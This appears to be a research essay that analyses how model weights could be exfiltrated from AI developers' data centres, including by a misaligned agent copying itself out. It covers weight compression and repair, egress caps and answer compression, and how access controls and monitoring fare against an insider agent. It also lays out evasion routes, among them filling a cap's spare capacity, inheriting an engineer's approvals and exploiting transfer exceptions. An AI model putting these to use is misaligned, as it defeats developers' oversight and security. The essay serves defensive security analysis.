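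Developers don't say how fast a connection their agents' machines have to the outside, and sending text to customers doesn't require a fast one. Even 4 TB of text a day averages only 370 Mbit/s, and at that rate a 5 TB copy would not finish overnight. But data centres also bring in training data and send out images, video and backups, and their connections are normally built for much more than text. On a connection like that, with no cap on outgoing data, bandwidth would not stop an agent from copying its weights out in one session.

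## Experiments on compressing weights before a transfer

Where a developer does cap outgoing data, the size of the weights matters again, and an agent could try to shrink them before sending.

Lossless compression shrinks weights only a little. Cloudflare's method, *Unweight*, reduced the size of a small Llama model by 15 to 22 per cent. According to Nikulin's technical report *Unweight* (2026), the eight bits that set a weight's rough magnitude in the common 16-bit format carry only about 2.6 bits of information. The other eight bits are nearly incompressible, so each weight still needs about 10.6 bits, and the compression ratio can't go much above 1.5.

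Larger savings require storing the weights less precisely, which engineers call quantisation. *ShamAN-Q* (2026) describes 4 bits per weight as well established and 2 bits as maturing. Going below 1 bit requires a different kind of format, because a format that stores every weight separately must use at least one bit for each.

Most of this research aims to make models that run efficiently while compressed. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief doesn't need this, because they can decompress the file after it arrives and retrain the model to repair the damage from compression. This is worthwhile as long as retraining costs far less than training a new model.

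### Results on two small models

Their method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared list, then repairs the expanded model with further training. They tested it on the open models Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B and compared it with AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that stay compressed while running. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores about 25.

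| Model | Bits per parameter | Ratio from 16 bits | Compressed and repaired | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5 uncompressed) | 2.03 | 7.9× | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9× | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6× | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5 uncompressed) | 3.01 | 5.3× | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1× | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5× | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The best result is the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which lost only 1.6 percentage points on MMLU. The paper calls this 16× compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Repairing the model after compression took a billion tokens of training, about one seven-thousandth of what Qwen2 originally received. When the researchers gave randomly chosen weights the same training, the score was 25.6, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. Prediction of ordinary text suffered more than the MMLU score, with perplexity,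 a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rising by about half.

Qwen2-7B did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits, or about half of its lead over guessing. AQLM did even more damage, scoring 14.5 points lower. Qwen2-7B's repair used only 50 million tokens, about 93 times fewer per parameter than the smaller model received, so more training might have recovered much of the loss. But if repair has to grow in proportion to the model, which nobody has tested, a trillion-parameter model would need about 670 billion tokens at the smaller model's ratio, and the repair would take substantial compute.

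### The range from 16× to 160×

*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, claimed compression of up to 16× with minimal trade-offs. The 2026 paper's abstract raises this to between 16× and 100×. A ratio of 100× means 0.16 bits per parameter, but the smallest file for which the paper reports an MMLU score had 0.58 bits per parameter. At that size, Qwen2-1.5B had lost 8 points on MMLU.

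The case for higher ratios comes from an experiment on Llama-3-70B. Brown and colleagues found that its compressed weights stayed very close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a ratio of 160×. They measured closeness by the average squared difference between the two sets of weights. They lacked the resources to run full evaluations on the Llama 3 models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model compressed 160× could still answer questions.

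Information theory gives a reason for doubt. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, notes that a standard mathematical transformation makes a model's weights look close to random draws from a bell curve. For independent draws of that kind, the smallest possible squared error at *b* bits each, as a share of the weights' total variation, is

*D* = 2^(−2*b*).

The limit on error is about 6 per cent at 2 bits, 20 per cent at 1.15 bits and 87 per cent at 0.1 bits. Real weights may have structure that lets a compression method beat the limit, but they would need an extraordinary amount of it for a 0.1-bit copy to be nearly exact. A more ordinary explanation for the low error is that the weights in large models tend to be small numbers, so the squared difference is small even when the copy preserves very little. A file of all zeros would also get a low error.

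Results from a direct test of milder compression are discouraging for a thief. In *All for 1-Bit*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compressed LLaMA-3-70B to 1 bit per weight, which keeps ten times as much data as the 160× figure allows. The model's average score on seven standard tests still fell from 79.1 to 61.8, and its perplexity tripled. They adjusted only the scaling factors afterwards, so a full repair might have recovered more. The 1-bit budget also covers only part of the model, so their version of Qwen3-14B took up 2.92 GB against 29.51 GB for the original, a reduction of 10× rather than 16×.

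The evidence therefore supports about 14× for one small model, with a repair. Ratios above 28× are extrapolation.

### Frontier-sized models and models already at 4 bits

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which seems right at moderate compression ratios. In *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) compressed two Llama 3.1 models to about 2 bits per weight. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 5.2 points on average, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 3.4.

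Unlike these models, the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Developers also often release them at 4 bits, which already achieves much of the possible saving. Kimi-K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3 with a trillion parameters, takes up about 595 GB as released. Dadgarnia and colleagues compressed its expert weights from 4.5 bits to 2.13 (both figures include scaling factors), a further reduction of only 2.1×. The model did about as well as before in mathematics and coding, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 89.3 to 76.6. The researchers attribute this drop partly to the sample text that guided the compression, which was mostly mathematics and code.

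*Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) compared three ways of shrinking one model's experts to between 2.13 and 2.75 bits. The compressed models kept 94 to 98 per cent of the original's score on general tests. The paper's own method, at 2.75 bits, kept 91 per cent on harder reasoning tests.

Compressing weights to even fewer bits has reduced performance far more. In *ProQuant*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) compressed the experts of a 35-billion-parameter model to an average of 1.5 bits per weight, and the model's average score fell from 87.3 to 60.9. It still solved school arithmetic problems almost perfectly, but its GPQA Diamond score dropped from 81.8 to 34.9. They lacked the resources to test larger models. Dadgarnia and colleagues credit an earlier method, QMoE, with compressing a model of trillion-parameter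 scale to below 1 bit per weight, so very small files are possible, but it is difficult to keep the abilities that make a frontier model worth stealing.

Chen and colleagues also found that common tests can understate the damage. When one rival method compressed a model to 2 bits, the model's score fell 3 points on tests that check which of several given answers it rates as most likely, but 31 points on tests where it had to write out its answers. The two sets of tests covered different subjects, but the gap is large enough to matter for Brown and colleagues' results on MMLU, which only requires a choice among four answers. Their scores may overstate how well the repaired models worked.

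An escaped model would need to do long tasks without help. Kim tested something close to this with DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls on average. Other people's compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B, at 3 bits per weight or fewer, solved at most 72 per cent as many tasks as the original, although some had matched it on short mathematics problems. Kim's own version solved 46 tasks at 2.5 bits, compared with 44 for the original, but only 33 at 2 bits. Kim tested only one model, with one attempt per task, but 2.5 bits is probably the best current guess at how far a thief could compress an agent without making it less capable. That would make 16-bit weights 6.4 times smaller and 4-bit weights 1.6 times smaller.

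### How much time a smaller file saves

Compressing a 1 TB copy of the weights 16× shrinks it to 62.5 GB. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, sending it would take 15 hours instead of 10 days. This assumes the weights are stored at 16 bits each. If they are stored at 8 or 4 bits, the same terabyte holds two or four times as many weights, and compression saves less time.

| Bits per parameter after compression | 1 TB stored at 16 bits | 1 TB stored at 8 bits | 1 TB stored at 4 bits |
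|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 2.5 | 38 hours | 75 hours | 6.3 days |
| 2 | 30 hours | 60 hours | 5 days |
| 1.15 | 17 hours | 35 hours | 69 hours |
| 1 | 15 hours | 30 hours | 60 hours |

None of these copies could be transferred within eight hours, which would require a compression ratio of 30×, or within one hour, which would require 240×. A three-day transfer would require 3.3×, so compression could make it possible. For a model stored at 16 bits, compressing to 2.5 bits per parameter would be enough, and the model would probably still work well. A model stored at 4 bits would have to be compressed to about 1.2 bits, where the newer results show serious damage.

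### Costs within the session

None of this counts the time spent compressing the weights, which comes out of the same session. Lee and colleagues needed about 27.6 hours on eight NVIDIA B200 chips, or 221 chip-hours, to compress Kimi-K2.5. That is more than three times the eight-hour overnight window. The experts can be compressed independently, so more chips would shorten the job, but finishing within the window would take about 28 chips even if the work divided perfectly. Quicker methods damage the model more. The one-pass method Lee and colleagues started from kept only 82 per cent of the original's reasoning score.

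Compression saves time overall only if it takes less time than it removes from the transfer. With *K* for the compression time and *R* in bytes per second, the condition is

*K* < (*S* / *R*) × (1 − 1/*C*).

Lee and colleagues' method would reduce Kimi-K2.5 from 595 GB to about 364 GB, assuming the whole file is expert weights. Compression would take 27.6 hours, and sending the 231 GB it saves would take longer than that only if the outgoing rate were below about 19 Mbit/s, or 200 GB a day. On a faster connection, an agent would finish sooner by sending the 4-bit files as they are. Under the cap of 100 GB a day, compressing first would shorten the whole job from 6 days to 4.8. Sending each part as soon as it was compressed would save more time.

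Compression also requires memory and storage. Dadgarnia and colleagues' method needs temporary memory two to five times the size of the weights it is working on, so it handles a large model piece by piece. The finished file must then be stored until the transfer is complete, and for a trillion-parameter model it takes up tens or hundreds of gigabytes.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates omit the computing done on the victim's servers, and that the developer might notice it. Their formula for the chance of detection depends only on how many days the theft lasts, so in their model compression always lowers that chance. In practice, compression replaces some days of quiet transfer with a burst of heavy computing on chips that other people want to use. How suspicious this would look depends on the agent's job. Compressing models is routine work at a company that serves them,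 and an agent assigned to it might already have a small version.

### Repair after the copy has left

Repairing a badly compressed model can work, and developers do it themselves. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model whose developers reduced its experts to about 2 bits, which they call "very aggressive and lossy by design". They then recovered accuracy through distillation, in which the damaged model learns to imitate an intact one. A thief with only the compressed copy would lack the intact model that this method requires.

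Retraining also needs much more hardware than running a model. An ordinary training set-up keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, so a trillion parameters would need 16 TB, or 200 chips with 80 GB each. Running the same model at 4 bits takes about seven chips. Some kinds of retraining need less hardware, but they change fewer of the weights and may repair less.

The choice of training data also affects how well a compressed model recovers its skills. When Kim tuned a 2-bit model only on records of coding work, it scored 77.3 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 97.7 for the original. Adding general material raised the score to 86. The public datasets that Brown and colleagues used to repair their models may be enough for general knowledge, but they are less likely to restore skills that a developer taught with private data.

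Extreme compression poses a further problem for a model escaping on its own, because the damaged copy would have to arrange its own repair. At 1.15 bits, the AQLM version of Qwen2-1.5B scored no better than guessing, and a model that impaired can't rent chips or manage a training run. The model would have to set everything up before leaving, or rely on people or another model outside. Extreme compression is therefore more useful to a well-equipped human thief than to a model acting alone, which would probably have to stop at a compression ratio that leaves it working.

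### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of altering weights to hinder theft or make it easier to trace. In the first, they trained a small model further so that its weights had fewer patterns that compression could use. This made compression 3 to 10 per cent harder. If that means 3 to 10 per cent more data, the 15-hour transfer would take at most an hour and a half longer.

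The second defence changes the weights on a running server at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could undo much of this with little effort for a single layer, though recovering a whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the defence is not sufficient alone. It targets slow thefts from running servers and would not protect a complete set of files in storage.

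The researchers prefer the third, a forensic watermark. It hides a short code in the weights that records when and where that copy was in use, and adding it to one layer takes a tenth of a second. The watermark can help a developer trace a stolen model and find out which server leaked it, but it doesn't stop a transfer. The code survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, the repair of Qwen2-1.5B used about 800 times as many tokens, after compression had already altered the weights heavily. The researchers also did not test the watermark against a thief trying to remove it.

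## Limits on the data leaving a data centre

A typical answer from a language model is a few kilobytes of text, and the weights that produced it are hundreds of millions of times larger. A developer can therefore cap the total data that may leave the machines holding the weights, so that customers still get their answers but copying the weights out takes days or months. This cap, called an egress limit, doesn't depend on recognising a thief, and it holds even if the thief controls every server behind it.

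Limits on outgoing data can protect few secrets. Source code or a batch of private emails would fit within any limit that lets a business operate.

### The 2024 proposal

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) compares the size of a model's weights with all the text the model would generate over its lifetime. If the text were smaller, a developer could set a lifetime upload limit too low for the weights to be stolen. Specialists probably knew of this idea before Greenblatt wrote about it.

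Greenblatt argued that a developer planning to run far more text through a model than it had trained the model on would usually do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected a company's best model to handle at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer than in training. Developers who follow the Chinchilla scaling rule, a guide to dividing a training budget between model size and data, train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt concluded that a model might generate roughly as many tokens as it has parameters.

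That last step is loose. Let *g* be the number of output tokens per training token, *c* the bits sent for each output token and *b* the bits stored for each parameter. Then

output / weights = 20 × *g* × *c* / *b*.

If a model writes as many tokens as it was trained on, and each token and each parameter takes 16 bits, the output is 20 times the size of the weights. The data sent out can be smaller than the weights only if most of the tokens the model handles are prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre, or if the answers are heavily compressed.

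In a worked example, Greenblatt estimated that GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would have 100 TB of weights. This assumes that GPT-4 compresses to 1 TB and that each generation has ten times as many parameters as the last. If GPT-6 wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, that text would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

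The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 bits per token. At 16 bits per token the same books would take up 1,600 TB, and at 1 bit they would take up 100 TB, the same as the weights. In an experiment that Greenblatt included in an appendix, Fabien Roger compressed a big model's answers to less than 1 bit per token by training a small model to predict them. Greenblatt thought that going below 0.1 would probably need further measures, such as training the big model to write more predictably.

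Greenblatt claimed no expertise in security and spent about four hours on the post. He estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply ensure that nobody gets the weights out without breaching the data centre's physical security. He put the chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without such a guarantee, at about 60%.

### How much text leaves

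Later estimates of traffic suggest that a cap on outgoing data would delay theft less than hoped. Rinberg and colleagues attribute 1 TB of text a day to OpenAI, and a single cap just high enough to allow that much would delay the theft of a 1 TB model by one day. At the corrected figure of 4 TB a day, the delay would be six hours.

Over six months, those rates total 180 to 730 TB. Several models share that output, so the total for OpenAI's best model is lower, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower to fit Greenblatt's stronger version. The forecast was wrong mainly about model size. Outside estimates put current frontier models at 1 to 10 TB, not 100, and Greenblatt had warned that the calculation ignored efficiency improvements that could make GPT-6 much smaller.

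A commenter on the post by Rinberg and colleagues reached similar totals from company announcements. OpenAI was handling 8.64 trillion tokens a day through its API in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. If a tenth of those were output tokens, at 2 bytes each, the output was 1.7 TB a day. Google's figure of about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025 gives about 7 TB a day on the same assumptions. The commenter then allowed for growth since, divided the traffic among data centres, and estimated 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day, which is in the same range as the size of the weights. Rinberg largely agreed.

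Dividing the total by the number of data centres is fair, because each site can have its own cap, sized for the answers it sends. If OpenAI's 4 TB a day came from ten sites in equal shares, each site would need to let out 400 GB a day, and sending 1 TB from any one of them would take two and a half days. The figure of ten sites is the commenter's guess, and the gain disappears if traffic grows faster than the number of sites or if an attacker can work at several sites at once. The cap also has to apply to a site's total traffic, because an attacker could combine separate allowances for thousands of machines, which quickly add up to more than the size of a model.

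### The share a thief could use

These times assume that the thief gets the entire allowance, so no customer would get an answer. Another commenter suggested that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed, and added that a thief who could use only a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long. Greenblatt had made the same point in 2024. To use much of the allowance, a thief would have to spend a long time faking a huge number of customers or tampering with a large part of the answers sent to real customers, who complain when their answers get worse.

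However, no developer can set a cap at exactly the average traffic, because demand has peaks. There is always some unused room, and a thief can fill it without disturbing anybody. If *E* is the cap and *U* the ordinary traffic, both per day, and the weights have size *S* and compression ratio *C*, a thief who leaves customers alone needs

(*S* / *C*) / (*E* − *U*) days.

A site that sends 400 GB of answers a day under a cap of 800 GB has 400 GB of spare capacity that could be used to copy out weights. Cutting the cap to 500 GB would reduce that spare capacity to 100 GB a day while still leaving room for the usual answers. An egress limit's value therefore depends largely on how closely it follows real demand, which outsiders can't estimate from total traffic.

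The developer also has to choose the period over which the cap applies. Rinberg mentions a standard technique that permits short bursts while holding the total over a longer period, such as a day, to a fixed amount. This suits uneven demand, but it could be a serious weakness against a theft within one session. Under a daily cap of 1 TB with no limit on speed, a 1 TB copy could leave over a 10 Gbit/s connection in 13 minutes, before the cap stopped any traffic. A daily cap therefore also needs a limit on the rate per second. Greenblatt wanted the outgoing cables themselves to be slow enough that a theft would take a long time even if the counting failed.

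Rinberg claims less for a cap than Greenblatt's stronger version does. In Rinberg's account, a cap is meant to slow a theft that would otherwise finish before people could react, so that it takes days or weeks. Monitoring and incident response are then meant to delay it for so long (two years, say) that newer models would have made the stolen one much less valuable.

### Compressing the answers

If the text leaving a data centre is compressed, the developer can lower the cap on outgoing data without affecting customers. Greenblatt proposed an inner data centre that holds the strong model and an outer one that deals with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model that the developer can accept losing. The inner centre uses the weaker model to compress each answer, and the outer centre uses its copy to restore the text.

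This works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the weak model gave it. A token with a probability of 90% takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Within the strong model's output, only tokens to which the weak model gave a low probability take up much space.

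Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far chatbot text can be compressed in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which already uses egress limits. On a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the open model Mistral-7B compressed the text about 5.6×, compared with 1.3× for the ordinary compression program gzip on the same tokens. The team then trained small add-ons for Mistral-7B, one for each of ten topics, and the ratio rose to 11× when the add-on's topic matched the text. In practice the system must pick an add-on before it has seen the answer. A program that chose from the customer's prompt alone picked the right add-on only 55% of the time, but the ratio was still 10× because even the wrong add-on had learned what chatbot answers are like.

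An 11× compression ratio is about 1.4 bits per token. At that rate, Greenblatt's eight billion books would take up about 140 TB, somewhat more than the 100 TB of weights.

Shortening answers before compressing them reduces the data further. When the researchers had Claude Opus rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as it could, and then compressed the result, the text shrank by a factor of about 26. The customer then receives the rewritten text instead of the original. Choosing answers for compressibility didn't noticeably reduce their accuracy in mathematics or coding, but the researchers didn't check whether the answers were clear or useful for teaching.

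The most extreme method resembles the game of twenty questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, which Opus answers. The inner site can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so only the ten bits of answers have to leave. That is 270 to 1,700 times less data than a full solution from Opus. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a scheme like this would lengthen a one-day theft to 250 days if it worked reliably.

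The method is far from reliable. On problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, Haiku recovered 23 to 72 per cent of the answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Most of that improvement came without Opus's help, so the ten bits seem to have carried very little of what Opus knew. When Haiku answered its own ten questions, it recovered 19 per cent of the school arithmetic problems, against 23 per cent with Opus's help. On one set of programming tasks the figures were 36 and 38 per cent, and in competition mathematics Haiku did slightly better alone. Opus could also see the correct solutions when it answered, which it couldn't do with a real customer.

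Ordinary lossless compression is the more realistic option, but it works only if the two copies of the weak model calculate exactly the same probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues note that differences in hardware, or in how requests are grouped, can change those probabilities slightly, and one small mismatch can garble everything after it.

The following table combines these figures for one site that sends 400 GB of text a day before compression, and assumes a cap of twice its compressed traffic. The last column also assumes that the thief has shrunk 16-bit weights to 2.5 bits each, roughly the lowest precision at which an agent kept its abilities in the experiments described earlier.

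| Compression of answers | Cap per day | 1 TB, using the whole cap | 1 TB, using only the spare half | Spare half, weights shrunk 6.4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 GB | 30 hours | 2.5 days | 9.4 hours |
| 5× | 160 GB | 6.3 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| 10× | 80 GB | 12.5 days | 25 days | 3.9 days |
| 20× | 40 GB | 25 days | 50 days | 7.8 days |

If answers are not compressed, a quiet thief with a well-compressed copy would nearly finish overnight, not counting the time needed to compress the weights. If answers are compressed 10×, the theft would take more than three days. All these times are five times longer for 5 TB of weights. A terabyte of weights already stored at 4 bits compresses less, so it would take four times as long to steal as the last column shows.

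Greenblatt suggested keeping the model's private reasoning and rejected draft answers inside the data centre. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on nearby servers with their own cap on outgoing data.

### What Anthropic has put in place

In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it announced egress limits, which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the model weights. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, most of them established practice elsewhere, and singles out egress limits as "more unique, experimental".

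Anthropic called these controls "preliminary". It expected to lower the rates over time until stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The rates in May 2025 were evidently not yet that low. The company also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general. Regardless of the rate, the work had already helped by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

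In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited the limits as a defence against its own models. It argued that they would make it harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to send out its weights and more likely that someone would catch it trying, for example an employee watching for jobs that use an unusual amount of outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic did not claim that the limits would make it impossible for the weights to get out. The limits were still on the list of controls in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of the next report. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls listed there and did not indicate which six.

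Anthropic describes its limits without giving a rate. Keeping the rate secret makes sense, because a thief who knew the cap and the normal traffic would know how fast they could safely send data out. But without it, nobody outside Anthropic can use the inequality given at the beginning to work out whether a copy would fit into one session.

In 2025 Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and it saw limits on outgoing data as a step towards that. It then set up a project to try out its main workflows under extreme security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the project as a very small simulation of isolated networks with limited remote connections. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to measure how much isolation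 would reduce productivity, and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

### A standard with hardware caps

The most demanding published specification is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March 2026 from the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit wants AI companies to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. The draft puts every system that touches the weights into a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that is itself cut off from the outside. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, which is meant to prevent a theft even if nobody detects the attempt.

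The draft gives no figure for the cap. It tells organisations to set one based on the size of the model and the threat, so that a theft would take unacceptably long. It assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where they aren't, the draft says the cap fails and requires other controls.

Thiergart and colleagues improve the odds that such a limit works by changing what the model is used for. The public can't reach any part of their network. They mainly have in mind a company that uses its models to automate its own AI research, since most of the data from that work can stay inside. To reduce the data that does leave, they suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results, or sending out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models then carry out elsewhere. A company that sells its best model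 to millions of people would have to give up those sales to use this design for that model.

The task force thanks Anthropic's deputy head of security, OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, among others, for their contributions. The draft says that these thanks don't imply endorsement, and they don't show that any of these companies has installed the caps. The draft counts a misaligned model that tries to exfiltrate itself as a form of insider threat, but it isn't written mainly with escaping models in mind and leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions.

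### What a cap leaves open

Developers have to move weights out of data centres themselves, which a strict cap on outgoing data would block. Anthropic served Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, so complete copies of the model had to reach systems run by several companies. Each such transfer needs either an exception to the cap or a separate route. The ordinary limit, however low, wouldn't stop an agent that could use the exception or disguise its own transfer as an approved one.

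Thiergart and colleagues close this gap by requiring any data above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, and by forbidding direct network connections between enclaves. This would be expensive, and they acknowledge that it might make training one model across several distant sites infeasible, because the machines have to exchange large updates throughout the run. They speculate that the sites could instead swap updates once a day by physical delivery.

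Copies in different places may also have different protection. Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to have equivalent security. Its 2025 report gives examples such as audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access, but doesn't mention egress limits among them or claim that the list is complete. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was saying by August 2026 that weights were getting harder to protect, partly because its computing was spread over providers with uneven security maturity. A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, so the loosest limit around any such copy is the one that matters.

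Research clusters are probably harder to cap than the servers that answer customers. Fine-tuning a model or studying its internals requires direct access to the weights, and researchers routinely move datasets and saved versions of models that are as large as the weights the cap is meant to protect. If a cluster's normal traffic includes transfers of several terabytes, a cap that permits them will also permit a theft of the same size, and one more large transfer won't look unusual. This is especially relevant to self-exfiltration because an agent that launches training runs for its developer works on a research cluster, where the arithmetic about customers' text doesn't apply.

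Any cap gives small models little protection, because they have fewer weights to send and companies tend to generate much more text with them. Both sides of Greenblatt's ratio therefore become less favourable to the defender. The extreme case is a private add-on to a public model, which Rinberg and colleagues put at 10 to 200 MB. From a survey of about 20 colleagues, they estimate that a small team sends out around 0.7 GB a day through ordinary AI use. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, a 100 MB add-on could leave in 2.4 hours. A cap would also give less protection against an agent willing to copy out a smaller related model instead of itself.

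A thief could also try to train a small model on a large model's answers inside the data centre, then send out the small model. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to do undetected because it would occupy many chips for a long time. He also thought it was not clearly easier than training a model elsewhere.

A cap protects only the weights behind it. If a backup or a forgotten test copy is stored outside the boundary, an agent that finds it faces only the limit that applies there, if any. Anthropic has a separate control meant to stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter. The agent must also be unable to change the cap. Rinberg points out that a limit can be as simple as the width of a wire, or fewer than 200 lines of code, which makes it easy to check. A wire is safer if the agent has permission to change the company's software.

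## Access controls and monitoring around the weights

A cap on outgoing data matters only once a thief can read the weights. Developers use access controls to prevent this, and monitoring to catch thieves who get through. In April 2026 Anthropic listed its ten most notable security controls, starting with the cap. Most are long-established defences against human thieves, and some work much less well against an AI agent that is already inside the company with an engineer's permissions.

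### Checks on identity, device, location and software

Several controls make stolen passwords useless. Employees log in with hardware security keys, small physical devices that work only with the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can use. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing weights. Operations on sensitive resources fail if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.

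An agent working for an engineer may pass the login, device and location checks without doing anything wrong, because the engineer has already logged in, the machine is approved, and the requests come from the right place. These checks therefore restrict an agent much less than a human thief, unless the developer gives agents their own identities with fewer permissions. The location check becomes useful again after an escape, because a copy running elsewhere couldn't use credentials it had taken to get back in and take more.

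Anthropic also allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. In 2025 it said that this rule, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". The rule stops a human intruder from running their own tools, but it looks like the weakest control on the list against an AI agent. A company that uses coding agents has already approved them and lets them run commands, and ordinary computers already have programs that copy files. The agents closest to the weights also probably work on servers rather than on the employees' devices that the rule covers.

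### Checks on the weights themselves

Two-party authorisation is stricter. As Anthropic described it in 2025, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. An agent can't touch a physical key or act as the second employee, so the procedure restricts it at least as much as a human thief. A lab that follows this procedure puts at least two people between the agent and the weights.

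However, the procedure applies to people, and software also has to read the weights. An inference server must load them each time it restarts, presumably without anyone's approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Some evidently remain, and an agent acting through one of them might not need a second person's approval.

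The approval also covers a person and a purpose, not each command run afterward. If an engineer gets access for a legitimate job and then gives the job to an agent, both approvals are genuine, and the agent has the engineer's access until it expires.

An agent might instead try to change the access controls, but Mythos Preview had no permission to manage them. It could still propose changes to the code that runs Anthropic's infrastructure. In April, people reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases, and a Claude model checked it for security problems and for differences between its stated purpose and its effect. Zvi infers from the August risk report that people no longer do most of these reviews. If so, this safeguard increasingly depends on one model detecting problems in another model's code.

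Network separation keeps environments of different sensitivity apart, so an intruder in one can't easily move to the next. It restricts an agent more completely than a person, because an engineer could walk to another machine or carry out a disk, while an agent can reach only what the network lets it reach. The control's weak point is human error in setting it up. Anthropic runs automatic tests for such errors, for example to confirm that traffic can't pass between two machines that should be isolated from each other. An agent can also look for these errors, faster than a human thief and at any hour.

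By the end of August, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This affects the second of the four conditions, that a route to the outside exists. An agent on such a cluster can't open a connection to an outside machine unless it uses an existing exception or gets somebody to create one. There must be some exceptions, since customers still receive answers.

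Anthropic's ban on writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter applies to both agents and people, because the cloud providers' policy systems enforce it. The ban doesn't cover other ways of moving weights out.

Human insiders also risk losing their jobs or going to prison, and it isn't obvious that anything comparable deters an AI agent.

### Which attackers the controls are meant to stop

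RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for AI weights in 2024. Each level describes the attackers a developer could probably withstand. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises them roughly as follows.

| Level | Attacks the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no specific target |
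| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

Anthropic's own standard, AI Safety Level 3, covers criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies, "basic" insiders and states using broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders and states that develop new chains of attack for a specific target. Anthropic therefore seems to aim for roughly SL3 against outside criminals but less than SL3 against insiders. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand the attackers the standard excludes.

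Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has continuing access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. Even a clumsy agent would meet that definition and fall outside the programme's scope if it maintained inference servers, while an expert hacking agent that fixed web pages would count as a basic insider and fall within the scope.

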